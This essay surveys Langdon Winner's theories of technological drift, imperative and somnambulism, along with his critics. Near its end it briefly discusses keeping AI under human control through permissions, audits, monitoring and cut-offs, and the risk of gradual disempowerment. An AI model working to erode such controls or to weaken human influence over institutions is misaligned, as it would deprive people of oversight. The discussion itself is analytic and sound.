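Public institutions still largely work this way. Andrews notes that someone who sues for damages in an American court typically has to show harm, and that legislatures and agencies also tend to wait until a problem has made headlines. He finds this unsatisfying but sees a reason for it, since institutions that wait for evidence are less likely to waste money on dangers that turn out to be trivial.

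Acting late can still help. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, decades after industry began using them, and the layer is slowly recovering. Winner's argument is strongest where the damage cannot be undone.

People can also know their interests and still lose. According to Itkonen, 85 percent of the Sevettijärvi herders objected to the new subsidy policy shortly after it was introduced, but the state kept it. Better forecasts would not have helped the herders much, because they had too little influence in Helsinki.

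### Technology assessment and Winner's doubts

Reformers of the time proposed a remedy called technology assessment. Researchers would study the likely effects of a new technology and publish their findings early enough for citizens and officials to act. In a 1969 report, Harvey Brooks, Herbert Simon and other students of technology observed that no institution had the job of making the strongest possible case *against* a technical trend. They wanted government agencies to bring many more groups into the discussion. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members.

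Winner summed up technology assessment as "empiricism plus renewed diligence" and compared it to putting an alarm clock under the pillow. Bennett (2021), in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, recalls that Winner had already attacked the movement in a 1972 essay, arguing that it was ill-equipped for the deepest problems. In Winner's view, the assessors still believed that society chooses and controls its technology, and thought society lacked only data. They had also promised in advance not to restrain anything. In *Democratic Shaping of Technology*, Winner later described the Office of Technology Assessment more mildly, as a logical step in the liberalism of Roosevelt's New Deal.

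His dismissal is hard to reconcile with his own distinction. If people could have foreseen the noise in cities, then an office that measured traffic noise in 1950 and published a forecast would have been useful. He would have to reply that nobody would have acted on it. That reply has some force, since the Office of Technology Assessment could only advise, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995. But it is an objection about power and will, and it doesn't refute the case for better information.

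Andrews suggests a more modest aim. In several of his examples, people tried to catch an innovation's bad effects after it was introduced but before it had spread widely. In northern Finland, an assessor would have had about four years between the arrival of the teacher's snowmobile and the 335th, which might have been enough time to notice that the reindeer were going wild.

### The means to the means

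Drift explains how a society changes by accident, but not why it keeps those changes and continues to build on them. Winner explained this with the technological imperative, the idea that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". He had illustrated it with his electric typewriter, which needed a power company.

Some of the requirements are instrumental, meaning that a device needs other devices, skills and organizations. Others are economic, because a device also needs supplies, and this may make something scarce that wasn't before. Hearts, for example, became scarce only after surgeons learned to transplant them.

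The things a technology needs in order to work may have requirements of their own. Winner took his main example from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery created a demand for coal and steam engines. The engines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. The need to transport all these goods helped bring about the railroad and the steamship, which also needed iron and coal. Each step made sense given the one before, and refusing it would have meant wasting what people had already built.

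One fairly small decision can therefore commit a society to a great deal, without its members knowing how much. Winner observed that once people depend on the result, the requirement also becomes a moral one, and anyone who opposes another power station looks malicious or mad. Sometimes the adjustment even comes first, as when governments that wanted to modernize studied countries that had already done so and rearranged their own societies for industries they did not yet have.

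The same thing happened on a small scale among the herders. Snowmobiles need petrol and spare parts, which come from far away and cost money. Pelto called the resulting dependence on outside supplies "de-localisation". Stammler notes that world oil prices and exchange rates now directly affect a herding family's budget. Helander-Renvall adds that herders need more reindeer to pay for the machines. Bigger herds put more pressure on the pastures, which leads to serious conflicts within the herding districts. The Skolts who bought the first machines had not agreed to any of this, but they could hardly go back once the tame herds were gone.

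Still, the imperative to supply what a technology needs holds only if people insist on keeping it, and the alternatives are sometimes more feasible than they look. The blog Cyborgology reported that after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's economics minister called the idea of abandoning nuclear power "idealistic but very unrealistic". Yet Japan kept its electricity on without a single working reactor for almost two years from September 2013. The minister had a point about the cost, since Japan had to burn a lot of imported gas and coal and later restarted some of the reactors.

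### The Kaiser's trains

Winner's most dramatic example of a commitment people could not take back comes from the outbreak of the First World War. He gives it in a later chapter, on how people lose control of complex systems, but it also tests the imperative.

On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany to mobilize. Under the Schlieffen plan, which the army had been preparing in various forms since 1892, most of its forces would attack France first and then turn on Russia. According to the historian Barbara Tuchman, just one of Germany's forty army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies. The timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

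Later that day a telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral. Wilhelm was delighted and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that he couldn't, because the arrangements had taken a year and nobody could change them now. If he tried, he said, the troops would arrive as a disorganized mob without supplies. Wilhelm then told the British king that "technical reasons" prevented him from countermanding mobilization, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare.

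Tuchman had evidence that Moltke was wrong. Moltke had not asked General Hermann von Staabs, who ran the General Staff's railway department in 1914. When Staabs learned of the conversation after the war, he was so insulted on his department's behalf that he wrote a book, *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* (Staabs, 1925), explaining how he could have moved four armies to the east. HistoryNet puts the figure at a million men in ten days and adds that the railway staff practised rerouting trains every year. The General Staff had also kept a separate plan for deployment in the east until Moltke let it lapse in 1913.

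Staabs was hardly a neutral witness, and keeping a million men supplied in Russia was a different problem from delivering them by rail. Nobody tried it. The British foreign secretary had made no such offer, and once that became clear Wilhelm had no reason to stop.

Winner knew of Tuchman's evidence and replied that it was no comfort to the Kaiser, who knew how to start the army moving but not how to stop it. That is true, but it changes what the example proves. Although the timetable was a serious obstacle, Wilhelm gave way that afternoon on the word of a general whose claim he could not check. He was in much the same position as the customers of a gas company that announces a shortage. The person who has to decide often can't tell whether a technological imperative is real or an expert has sincerely declared one that does not exist. The episode is also a poor example of drift, since officers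 had deliberately planned the rigid timetable, year after year.

### What Solon already knew

Winner himself raised the objection that none of this may have much to do with technology in particular. An old tradition holds that people have never been able to foresee all the results of what they do, with or without machines. The Athenian statesman Solon warned in a poem that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. Machiavelli compared fortune to a river in flood. Hannah Arendt, writing in 1958, held that every action sets off further reactions, so its consequences have no limit. Winner also conceded, when discussing the imperative, that any serious decision, such as having a child, commits people to things they did not expect.

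His explicit answer is that people expect to choose and control technologies. A Greek who went to war knew that he was in the hands of the gods, whereas someone who buys a machine thinks of it as a means to an end and is unprepared when it turns out to be more than that. This is a good reason to find the subject interesting, but the difference it identifies is in people's expectations rather than in the consequences. People also expect to control the laws they pass, and laws often have unforeseen results.

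Winner implies a better answer when he remarks that having a technology is like having a child, except that the technology's conditions are "even more routinized and extensive". The consequences of many human acts fade, or people can let them go. But a technology in daily use needs fuel, parts and trained staff every day, whether or not anybody still thinks that adopting it was a good idea. If the Skolts had decided in 1970 that the snowmobile was a mistake, they would still have needed petrol that winter, because the reindeer were wild.

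## Winner's case: adopting technology while asleep

Winner's technological somnambulism is the failure to examine new technologies at all, even when they will plainly alter how people work, travel or bring up children. It differs from technological drift, which could happen even in a society that examined every new machine carefully, because some consequences are too hard to foresee.

### Where the word came from

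Writers on technology usually credit the idea of technological somnambulism to Winner's 1983 essay "Technologies as Forms of Life", which he reprinted as the opening chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (Winner, 1986). But he had already used the word in *Autonomous Technology*, where he wrote that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" characterizes the politics of technology on the left, right and centre. A few pages later he compared the public to the sleepwalker in *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari*, a German silent film in which a showman sends the sleepwalker out to commit murders.

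The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan used the word earlier still, in *Understanding Media* (1964). He quoted the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff, who had told an audience at Notre Dame that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how people use them. McLuhan called this "the voice of the current somnambulism" and pointed out that one could say the same of the smallpox virus. Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations* lists a second passage, about people who follow the trend of their age "with equal somnambulism" whichever way it runs.

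Winner knew McLuhan's work and mentioned him in the 1977 book, though he may have arrived at the image on his own. Both men attacked the belief that technology is neutral. McLuhan thought each new medium numbs the people who adopt it, while Winner put more of the blame on habits of thought, which people could in principle change.

### Why people do not look

One of these habits is faith in progress. The idea of progress once included education and moral improvement, but by the twentieth century it had come to mean only technological progress. Winner observed that candidates for public office still had to say they were confident that the next innovations would make life better. Anyone who is sure of that has little reason to ask what else the innovations will do. In 2000, Winner told Brien in *On Technologies as Forms of Life and Other Matters* that the worship of technology had become so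 intense that "sleeprunning" might be a better term than "somnambulism".

People also divide technology into making and using. Engineers and repairmen deal with how things work. Everyone else picks a thing up, uses it and puts it down, as in the tool-use model. Neither group has the job of asking how the thing changes how the people around it live. Winner reported that when he asked friends in engineering what the founding principles of their discipline were, the question always puzzled them.

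He thought the deepest cause was the purpose of technology itself. People build a device so that they can have a result without repeating the work. They want light without thinking about generators, and groceries without understanding the distribution network. He therefore called technology a "license to forget". Winner remarked of the technological world, "I live here too," and did not deny its benefits.

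The argument confuses not knowing how a technology works with not noticing its effects. A woman who has never looked under the bonnet of a car may know that cars have emptied the shops in her town, while her mechanic may never have thought about it. Winner's own later essay similarly holds that knowing how cars are built and operated does little to explain how they affect everyday life. If so, forgetting how the engine works can't explain why people don't notice what happened to the shops. Convenience may still be part of the reason, because people seldom question something that gives them no trouble.

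### A greeting from a car

Winner described what people overlook with a phrase from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that speaking a language is part of an activity, or a "form of life", such as giving orders or guessing riddles. Winner applied the phrase to technologies that people have built so much of their routine around that they can hardly imagine living without them.

Winner's best illustration is a pair of neighbours going the same way along a street, one on foot and one in a car. The walker can look in a shop window or pick a flower. The driver has to treat whatever is in front of him as an obstacle. He wants to ask the walker to dinner on Saturday, so he slows down, honks, opens the window and shouts. The walker is startled and cannot make out the words. Then another driver honks from behind, and the first has to move on without an answer.

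The car runs well and its owner drives it properly, so there is nothing to criticize under the tool-use model. Yet a simple invitation has become difficult, and in a city where nearly everyone drives, the same thing will happen to many ordinary encounters.

Winner added that in places built for cars, walking can look suspicious. He cited the Supreme Court case of Edward Lawson, whom the San Diego police repeatedly arrested on his late-night walks. This is a poor example because Lawson was Black and often walked in mostly white neighbourhoods, which may explain the arrests better than the local reliance on cars.

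Television shows how such a change can happen without anyone deciding on it. The engineers who developed it and the families who bought the first sets did not intend it to become what Winner called the universal babysitter. He compared adopting a technology to signing a social contract and finding out the terms afterwards. When people told him anyone can turn a television off, he replied that this is true only in a trivial sense. A person who gets rid of the set still lives among neighbours who talk about the programmes and vote for candidates they have seen on them.

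Winner exaggerated when he wrote that Americans watched television for seven hours a day. That was roughly how long the average household had a set switched on, and individuals watched much less. But his argument depends only on television having become central to public life, which it had by the 1980s.

Winner wrote that people should ask questions in advance only when a technology will substantially change what they do and absorb a lot of society's resources. He did not want a public inquiry into every gadget, because many innovations are harmless or trivial.

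### The founders asleep in Philadelphia

If technologies arrange people's lives in this way, they function partly as laws. Winner distinguished the view that technology *requires* legislation from his own view that technology *is* legislation. On the first view, officials estimate risks, compare costs with benefits and try to distribute both fairly. Technology assessment takes this approach, and Winner likened it to measuring the tread marks after a bulldozer has run over you. Such officials can limit exhaust emissions, but they are less likely to ask whether a town should be laid out so that everybody needs a car.

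The treatment of disabled people shows what Winner meant when he described technology as legislation. For decades American buses, buildings and pavements had steps and kerbs that many disabled people could not get past. No statute barred them from public life, but these obstacles had much the same effect. Winner thought the designers had mostly been neglectful rather than hostile. Once disabled people organized in the 1970s and drew attention to the problem, engineers and architects redesigned a wide range of things. Their response also suggests that technological somnambulism need not be permanent.

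Winner argued that new technologies add up to a kind of constitution, and that hardly anybody debates its provisions. If the men who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write the American constitution had "slept through the convention" and never said a word, he suggested, they would have dealt with constitutional questions much as people now deal with technological ones.

The image of sleeping delegates leaves out the people who build technologies, who are awake. In one of Winner's own examples, Cyrus McCormick II spent about half a million dollars in the 1880s on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled workers who had organized a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.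 McCormick knew what he was using the machines to do, and his workers almost certainly did too. Somnambulism describes the inattention of the public, which can be very useful to people who are paying attention.

### Everyone has an excuse

Courts do not usually blame sleepwalkers for what they do, so Winner's metaphor could imply that people are not to blame for how they adopt technology. Loeb notices this implication in *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a review of the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, and argues that Winner refuses to accept sleepwalking as an excuse. Winner does end his essay by insisting that people admit their responsibility for the world they are making. His 1977 book is gloomier, because he tried to show in it how large systems make responsibility hard to assign.

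Part of the trouble is that nobody sees the whole operation, so people can do their own jobs well while it fails. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advised the Pentagon, reviewed the American bombing of North Vietnam. It concluded that the raids had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence officers had carefully counted the bridges and railway tracks destroyed, but had not systematically studied whether the damage made the enemy less able or less willing to fight.

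Responsibility can also disappear when people do see what is happening. Lieutenant William Calley stood trial for the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. He argued that he was a mere cipher in the vast mechanism of the army. His superiors said they had not known and could not control everything in the field. Closeness to the killing and distance from it both served as excuses, and Winner called this an arrangement in which "everyone is safe except the victims".

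Winner generalized from such cases. In ordinary ethics, a driver who injures a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a speeding car has an excuse, because the circumstances were unusual. In a large organization, circumstances that provide an excuse are normal. Everyone depends on others for information and orders, so anyone can produce a plausible excuse. Winner therefore doubted that teaching engineers ethics would help much if they then went to work in organizations that make responsible conduct nearly impossible.

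Winner went too far when he said that the notion of moral agency "begins to dissolve". A court martial convicted Calley of murder. An Israeli court had already rejected the plea of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps and claimed to have been a small cog. Winner too readily accepted Eichmann's picture of himself as a dutiful functionary, and historians have since found ample evidence that Eichmann was a committed Nazi. Winner also discussed "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange beforehand not to hear about misdeeds, but that arrangement is itself a choice for which others can blame them.

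These cases support a narrower claim, that large systems make blame hard to trace and easy to avoid, especially for people near the top. Calley was the only soldier convicted over My Lai. Even the narrower claim is worrying, because the prospect of blame restrains people. Winner quoted a retired general who had noticed in war games that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to call in enormous firepower. This was one man's impression, and Winner said he knew of no rigorous study.

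### The reply to Minsky

Winner saw the same difficulty coming in computer science. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, argued that computers do only what people instruct them to do. Minsky (1961) objected in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that a programmer might set up an "evolutionary system" whose limits he did not know and perhaps could not understand. The programmer would then not fully know what the program was going to do, and Minsky inferred that he would not be fully responsible for it or deserve full credit for it.

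Winner suspected that Minsky was thinking only of pleasant surprises, such as brilliant play at checkers. He asked what would stop an incomprehensible program from "developing a lethal edge". Nobody could rely on the programmer to stop it, and by Minsky's reasoning nobody could hold him fully responsible afterwards. This worry was mostly hypothetical in 1977, but Minsky's description now fits the trained AI systems people use every day.

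Winner made Minsky's conclusion look alarming but did not say where the reasoning fails. The weak step is from "he could not predict it" to "he is not fully responsible for it". A man who keeps a tiger in his garden cannot predict whom it will bite, but his neighbours will still blame him when it bites someone, because he knew tigers are unpredictable and kept one anyway. A programmer who releases a program he knows he cannot predict is in a similar position.

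Winner came close to this answer in his next chapter, on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life and runs away the same night. The creature is harmless at first. He learns to speak and read, and when he meets Victor more than two years later, he asks his maker to do his duty towards him. Winner thought Victor's great failing was abandoning his creation with no plan for its place among human beings. If he is right, makers owe continuing care to the things they release, whether or not they could have foreseen the results. This principle is easier to apply to Victor, who worked alone, than to a company where thousands of people each contribute a part.

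### Switching things off in order to learn

At the end of the book, Winner proposed a way to wake people up, which he called epistemological Luddism. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Winner's version was "epistemological", meaning concerned with knowledge, because he wanted people to disconnect a technology for a while, without smashing it, to find out what it had been doing.

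The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim had explained why inspection alone is not enough. He ran an institution for disturbed children and tried to consider how each new convenience would affect life there. The advantages were always obvious, but he often noticed the drawbacks only after long use. By then the staff relied on the device, and each drawback seemed too small to justify giving it up, though together the drawbacks had changed the place for the worse.

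Winner's method goes roughly as follows:

1. A group agrees in advance to do without some device or system for a time. He suggested the car, the television or the telephone.
2. The members record what they miss, including any discomforts and sudden "needs". Winner expected something like an addict's withdrawal and wanted them to treat it as data.
3. They use these observations to work out how the technology had shaped their habits and their dealings with one another.
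4. They decide whether to bring it back, and if so in what form.

An institution such as a school or government agency could do the same by disconnecting a crucial link in its operations. Its staff would then have to ask what the institution was for.

Winner knew of no epistemological Luddites, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on occasion. He expected the experiment on institutions to produce chaos, and he admitted that many readers would find his ideas impractical. He presented the method as inquiry and not a solution, because he did not think anyone yet knew how to build a different kind of technology. The counterculture of the 1960s had tried to live differently, and managers soon adopted its bell-bottoms and medallions, but it left the underlying systems as they were.

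Winner should have had more doubts about one version of the plan. He wrote that the best experiments would be to refuse to repair systems as they break down, and his examples of systems that society was propping up included water supply, power and sewers. Two pages earlier he had said that he did not advocate anything that would endanger life or safety. A city that lets its sewers fail will learn a lot about them, but it will also expose its residents to diseases such as cholera.

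In *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann reads the proposal more modestly, as a small test, or even a thought experiment, that puts two ways of life side by side so that the familiar one starts to look questionable. Winner's driver and pedestrian are one such pair. Another is the whale surfacing near a nuclear power station off the California coast, the sight that gave *The Whale and the Reactor* its title. Nordmann compares these scenes to what the critic Walter Benjamin called dialectical images, which jolt people the way the outside world jolts a dreamer who is waking up.

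Imagining life without a technology is much safer than actually going without it, but it gives up a good part of the value of Winner's method. Winner wanted people to discover dependencies they did not know they had, which is hard to do by imagination. Someone who pictures a week without a telephone will mostly picture the inconveniences he already expects.

In a 2020 interview that Nordmann quotes, Winner described asking his students to spend one week without a technology they depended on and write down what happened. But a student who gives up her phone while her friends keep theirs learns what it is like to be left out of their plans. She and her friends can learn how they would make plans without phones only if they all give them up together.

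Nordmann suggests that the Covid-19 pandemic was a huge, involuntary experiment of this kind. When offices closed in 2020, millions of people stopped commuting at the same time. Many found they could do much of their work at home, and some employers never went back to five days a week in the office. Working from home was possible largely because of video calls, which most of these workers had taken up within a few weeks and with very little debate.

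## The opposing case: people choose technologies and can change them

Programmers designed the video-calling software of 2020, companies sold it, and thousands of employers decided to pay for it. Winner's critics think people like these are behind every case in which technology is said to escape human direction, and that talk of "autonomous technology" makes them harder to see.

### The people behind the noun

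In *The autonomy of technology* (1987), the philosopher Joseph Pitt argued against Ellul that anyone who calls technology autonomous has started from a fundamentally wrong place. His later book, *Thinking About Technology*, defined technology as "humanity at work". On this definition, technology is a carpenter's use of a hammer, not the hammer itself. If technology is something people do, it makes little sense to ask whether it controls them.

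According to *Are We Thinking About Technology?*, Wicklein, Hames and Rufo's (2001) review of the book, Pitt granted that inventions can get away from their inventors but called this a trivial kind of autonomy. The inventor loses control because other people use the device, convert it and improve it. Pitt concluded that "those who fear reified technology really fear men", where reifying technology means treating an abstraction as a thing. He also suspected that the mystique of technology helps people escape responsibility. The Kaiser's "technical reasons" of August 1914 are a good example, since they came from a general's refusal to change his plan.

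The reviewers objected that Pitt's definition of autonomy was too strict. He took it to mean freedom from influence in development and use, and no person is autonomous in that sense either. Their own alternative is no better. They called projects such as the Three Gorges Dam autonomous because nobody can reverse them, but a person who breaks a window can't reverse that either, and this doesn't make the window autonomous.

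Pitt's argument works better against Ellul than against Winner, who agreed that people are present at every step but doubted that they were in a position to act differently. In *Organic Necessity*, the philosopher Davis Baird described Pitt's view as a comic picture, in which people learn the facts and act accordingly, and his own as a tragic one. Pitt still has to show that the people he points to could have acted differently.

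The cultural historian Leo Marx objected to the word "technology". Marx (1997) pointed out in *Technology* that for most of the nineteenth century the word usually meant a treatise on the mechanic arts. The modern sense became common only after the First World War. Marx thought people had needed a new word for things like the railroad because "machine" did not cover the corporation, the telegraphers and brakemen, or the laws that standardized track gauges and time zones.

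Marx considered the new word "technology" hazardous as the subject of an active verb, as in "Technology is changing the way we live." Someone told that railroad directors are changing the way we live can ask what the directors get out of it, a question that the sentence about technology does not prompt.

Marx also described how people lost sight of the ends that technology was meant to serve. Franklin and Jefferson had valued inventions as a means to a free and just society. By 1847, when Senator Daniel Webster opened a new stretch of railroad in New Hampshire, he could talk as if the railroad were progress in itself. Marx's account is very close to reverse adaptation, but it adds that the change was convenient for Webster's most important constituents, who were factory owners, merchants and financiers.

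Marx's history of the word "technology" also gives Winner some support. Marx noted that nobody could draw clear lines between a railroad's equipment, its workforce and its finances. If so, the word is vague partly because it really is hard to say who is in charge of such a system.

Careless grammar does not always hide the people who profit, either. Technology and Society criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as a force that acts on Americans from outside in an October 2025 video. Yet in the same video he complained about a small number of multi-billionaires, and proposed higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. But neither measure would change how companies build AI, which is closer to what worried Marx.

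### How the bicycle got its shape

Pitt and Marx insisted that people choose technologies, and a group of sociologists and historians set out to study how they do so. Pinch and Bijker (1984) gave the approach its best-known statement in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, and called it social constructivism. It holds that what counts as working depends on who is using the thing and what for. It therefore rejects the idea that one design beats another simply because it works better, and the historian has to explain why people came to agree that a design worked.

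In this method, the historian first identifies the "relevant social groups", each with a shared understanding of what the device is, then lists the problems each group has with it and the proposed solutions. The groups understand the same machine differently, which Pinch and Bijker called interpretative flexibility, so they may want incompatible things from it. Their disagreement ends in *closure*, when they stop treating the design as a problem.

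Pinch and Bijker's example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, the penny-farthing. Its riders were "young men of means and nerve", who used it mainly for sport. They liked to be seen on a tall, fast machine that could throw its rider, but to almost everyone else it was dangerous. Women were supposed to ride tricycles. Pinch and Bijker quote a magazine that told a young woman in 1885 that bicycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Some people hated bicycles altogether and threw stones at the riders or pushed sticks into the wheels.

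Some conflicts over the high-wheeled bicycle had technical solutions, such as a lower wheel. Others had legal or moral ones. A woman in a skirt could not easily ride a high-wheeler, and people could solve this by redesigning the machine or by accepting women in trousers.

The air-filled tyre shows how closure can come about. According to UMSL's lecture notes *The Social Construction*, John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and raised engineering difficulties, and sporting cyclists were not concerned about vibration. When the tyre turned out to be faster, the sporting cyclists accepted it as the solution to a problem they did care about, and people stopped objecting. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle took about nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, to settle into its familiar form. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later discussion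 of the method, makes the general claim that design stops when the relevant groups accept that the device works for them, whether or not it works in some objective sense.

This is good evidence against the view that machines develop along a fixed track, but weaker evidence against Winner. A bicycle is a free-standing device that one person can buy, ride and judge, so it is more like Winner's example of a handsaw than his example of an electricity network. Cyclists also got the design they wanted, but that did not secure the bicycle's place as a means of transport. Rosen (2002) describes how, in two or three decades, roads and suburbs built for cars made cycling more hazardous, and people came to think of the bicycle as sports equipment or a child's toy.

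### Winner's reply

Winner had already conceded much of this case in his 1980 essay, where he wrote that the advice to look for the social forces behind a device "has an obvious wisdom". He objected that, taken literally, the advice implies that technical things don't matter at all, and that once we have identified the power holders behind an innovation, there is nothing left to explain.

He answered the constructivists at length in a presidential address, which he published as *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993). A black box, here, is a device that people use without asking what went into it. Winner agreed that the constructivists had opened the box and found choices inside, but he had four complaints about what they left out:

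- They studied where technologies come from and lost interest in what the technologies then did to people's lives.
- They followed the groups that took part in the argument and had little to say about people who never got a hearing, or about options that never came up.
- They explained design by the immediate interests of the groups involved, and did not ask whether some deeper economic or cultural pattern lay behind many such episodes.
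- They declined to say whether any of the results were good or bad.

The second complaint is the most damaging to the method. Sportsmen and manufacturers left magazines, advertisements and patents, but groups without money or a newspaper leave far fewer records. A historian who searches the archive for relevant groups will therefore tend to find those that already had influence.

Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, defended the constructivists. He said their relativism was only a method, so a historian can refuse to explain a design's success by its efficiency and still think the design is unjust. He added that the weaker groups in a controversy usually know their own interests quite well, and need resources more than a philosopher's moral advice. Most importantly, he argued that closure is never final, because people can always reopen a black box,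 "provided that enough work is done".

Winner could accept that condition and still say that, for a national electricity system, the work is more than anyone will ever do. Aibar also admitted that the groups are unequal and that closure is seldom democratic. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg thought the old determinism had rightly been abandoned, but regretted that its successors had split technology into so many case studies that the big questions about modern society were lost. One of those questions is how much work it takes to open the box, and whether the amount grows.

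### Young systems and old ones

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared how Berlin, Chicago and London built their electricity supply between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in all three cities had access to much the same equipment, but politics shaped the systems they built, which were very different. In Chicago, one company bought up its rivals and ran a few large stations. London's local authorities guarded their independence, and the city ended up with dozens of small utilities using different voltages and frequencies.

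Hughes then noticed that as systems aged, influence increasingly ran the other way. He called this *technological momentum*. A mature system has specialists trained to do one thing, equipment good for little else, huge fixed structures, and a bureaucracy whose members have careers in the system. All of these make the system harder to redirect.

One of his examples is the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia by combining hydrogen with nitrogen under high pressure. The war left it with enormous plants and a large staff of experts. After the war, these experts looked for other ways to use hydrogen and high pressure. They made methanol, and then petrol from coal. The petrol was far too expensive to compete with imported oil, and in December 1933 the new Nazi government agreed to guarantee its price and sales. Winner could have used this as an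 example of managers who find a new mission and then control the politics around it.

Hughes did not think momentum was irresistible. An old system can change if enough of its parts come under pressure at once. American carmakers had built large, fuel-hungry cars for decades, but after the 1973 oil embargo they faced expensive petrol, Japanese competition and new federal standards at the same time, and they changed.

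The idea of momentum is hard to test, because whenever a system changes, one can say afterwards that it had less momentum than it seemed to. To make a real prediction, somebody would have to measure the system's specialized skills and equipment beforehand.

If Hughes is right, reverse adaptation describes old systems fairly well but is wrong about young ones. That makes somnambulism a more serious problem, because the public doesn't think about a technology in its early years, when it could easily choose differently, and starts to only after the power stations are built. The British scholar David Collingridge described the same problem in 1980, arguing that people don't know what a technology will do while it is easy to change, and that by the time they know, it is hard to change.

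### Awake and still adopting

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a different compromise in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He thought both camps could be right because they looked at different scales. A historian who studies one factory closely will find arguments, accidents and choices, while someone who looks at ten thousand years will see farming, writing and firearms spread almost everywhere, whatever people thought of them.

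Dafoe proposed a mechanism to explain the larger pattern and called it military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organize themselves around them. Some of these combinations make a society richer or better at war, and it then conquers its neighbours, drives them out of markets or frightens them into imitating it. After enough rounds of this competition, the combinations that confer power are common and the others are rare, even though each society may have chosen freely.

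Japan's history fits well with the idea that competition drives countries to adopt technologies. The Tokugawa shoguns could restrict gunmaking for more than two centuries while they kept the country at peace and largely closed to foreigners. Twenty years after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles, and its first railway. More generally, countries have adopted new technologies faster in periods when power was spread among several rivals.

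The sooner a technology gives countries an advantage over their rivals, the less choice competition leaves them about how to adopt it. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of Power*, argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer affect military strength broadly but after a long delay, mostly by making the whole economy more productive. A country that is slow to electrify its farms will not lose a war next year as a result, so it has time to decide how to electrify them and perhaps to negotiate with its rivals.

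Dafoe's account accepts the technological imperative and explains it by rivalry, a cause that Winner never quite supplied. It also supports Winner's suggestion that large systems survive when their managers secure demand. But it removes most of the grounds for his hope. Winner thought that people adopt technologies because they don't examine them, yet Japan's leaders examined Western armies closely, sent missions abroad, argued about what to copy, and still built a Western-style army. If rivalry is the cause, a public debate inside one country won't be enough, because its rivals would also have to agree.

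This is close to a literal mechanism, even without AI. Selection favours the pattern whether or not anyone intends it, and the pattern should weaken when the rivalry does. But people still make each decision, and they sometimes refuse.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed version of the opposing case about AI in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They explicitly rejected technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is itself an agent that determines its own future. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expected it to transform the economy over decades.

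Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, the first use of those products, and *diffusion*, in which organizations rearrange their work around them. Laboratories can move fast in the first stage, but diffusion depends on training, law, liability and habit. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and workflow as well as replace the steam engine. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They expected diffusion to be slowest where mistakes can kill people.

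Their argument about control depends on distinguishing capability from power. A very capable system has only as much power as somebody gives it. Companies and regulators can limit its permissions, audit it, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, and a growing share of human work will consist of doing so. They also think that firms have a commercial reason to keep control, because an unpredictable system is a poor product.

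They later narrowed the claim in a joint statement, published in November 2025 with several of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems. So "control stays with people" is partly advice, and describes what will happen if institutions follow it.

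The events of 2026 have weakened one part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there were relatively few real-world mental tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it has in chess. Research mathematics now looks like one of them, since AI systems have proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for generations. AI has also spread quickly in some fields, and programmers adopted coding agents within a couple of years. Their explanation holds up better than their timescale, because these are fields where a computer can check much of the work and a failed attempt hurts nobody. The economy as a whole has shown no comparable leap, as they predicted, but twenty months is too short to test a forecast about decades.

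AI companies have sometimes paused work on their own models, so people can still stop some AI development. Some people worry that gradual disempowerment could take away that ability. The term refers to the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people who kept them responsible.

Electricity, cars and television all spread over decades, which gave people time to choose. The deeper problem with using slow diffusion as an answer to Winner is that he complained people don't use that time.

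### Going back

Constructivists can show that people once had a choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor can show that people often have time to make one. Winner could accept both points and still say that people cannot undo the choice once millions depend on the technology. To refute him, this side has to give examples of institutions that reversed an entrenched system without causing more hardship than their people could bear.

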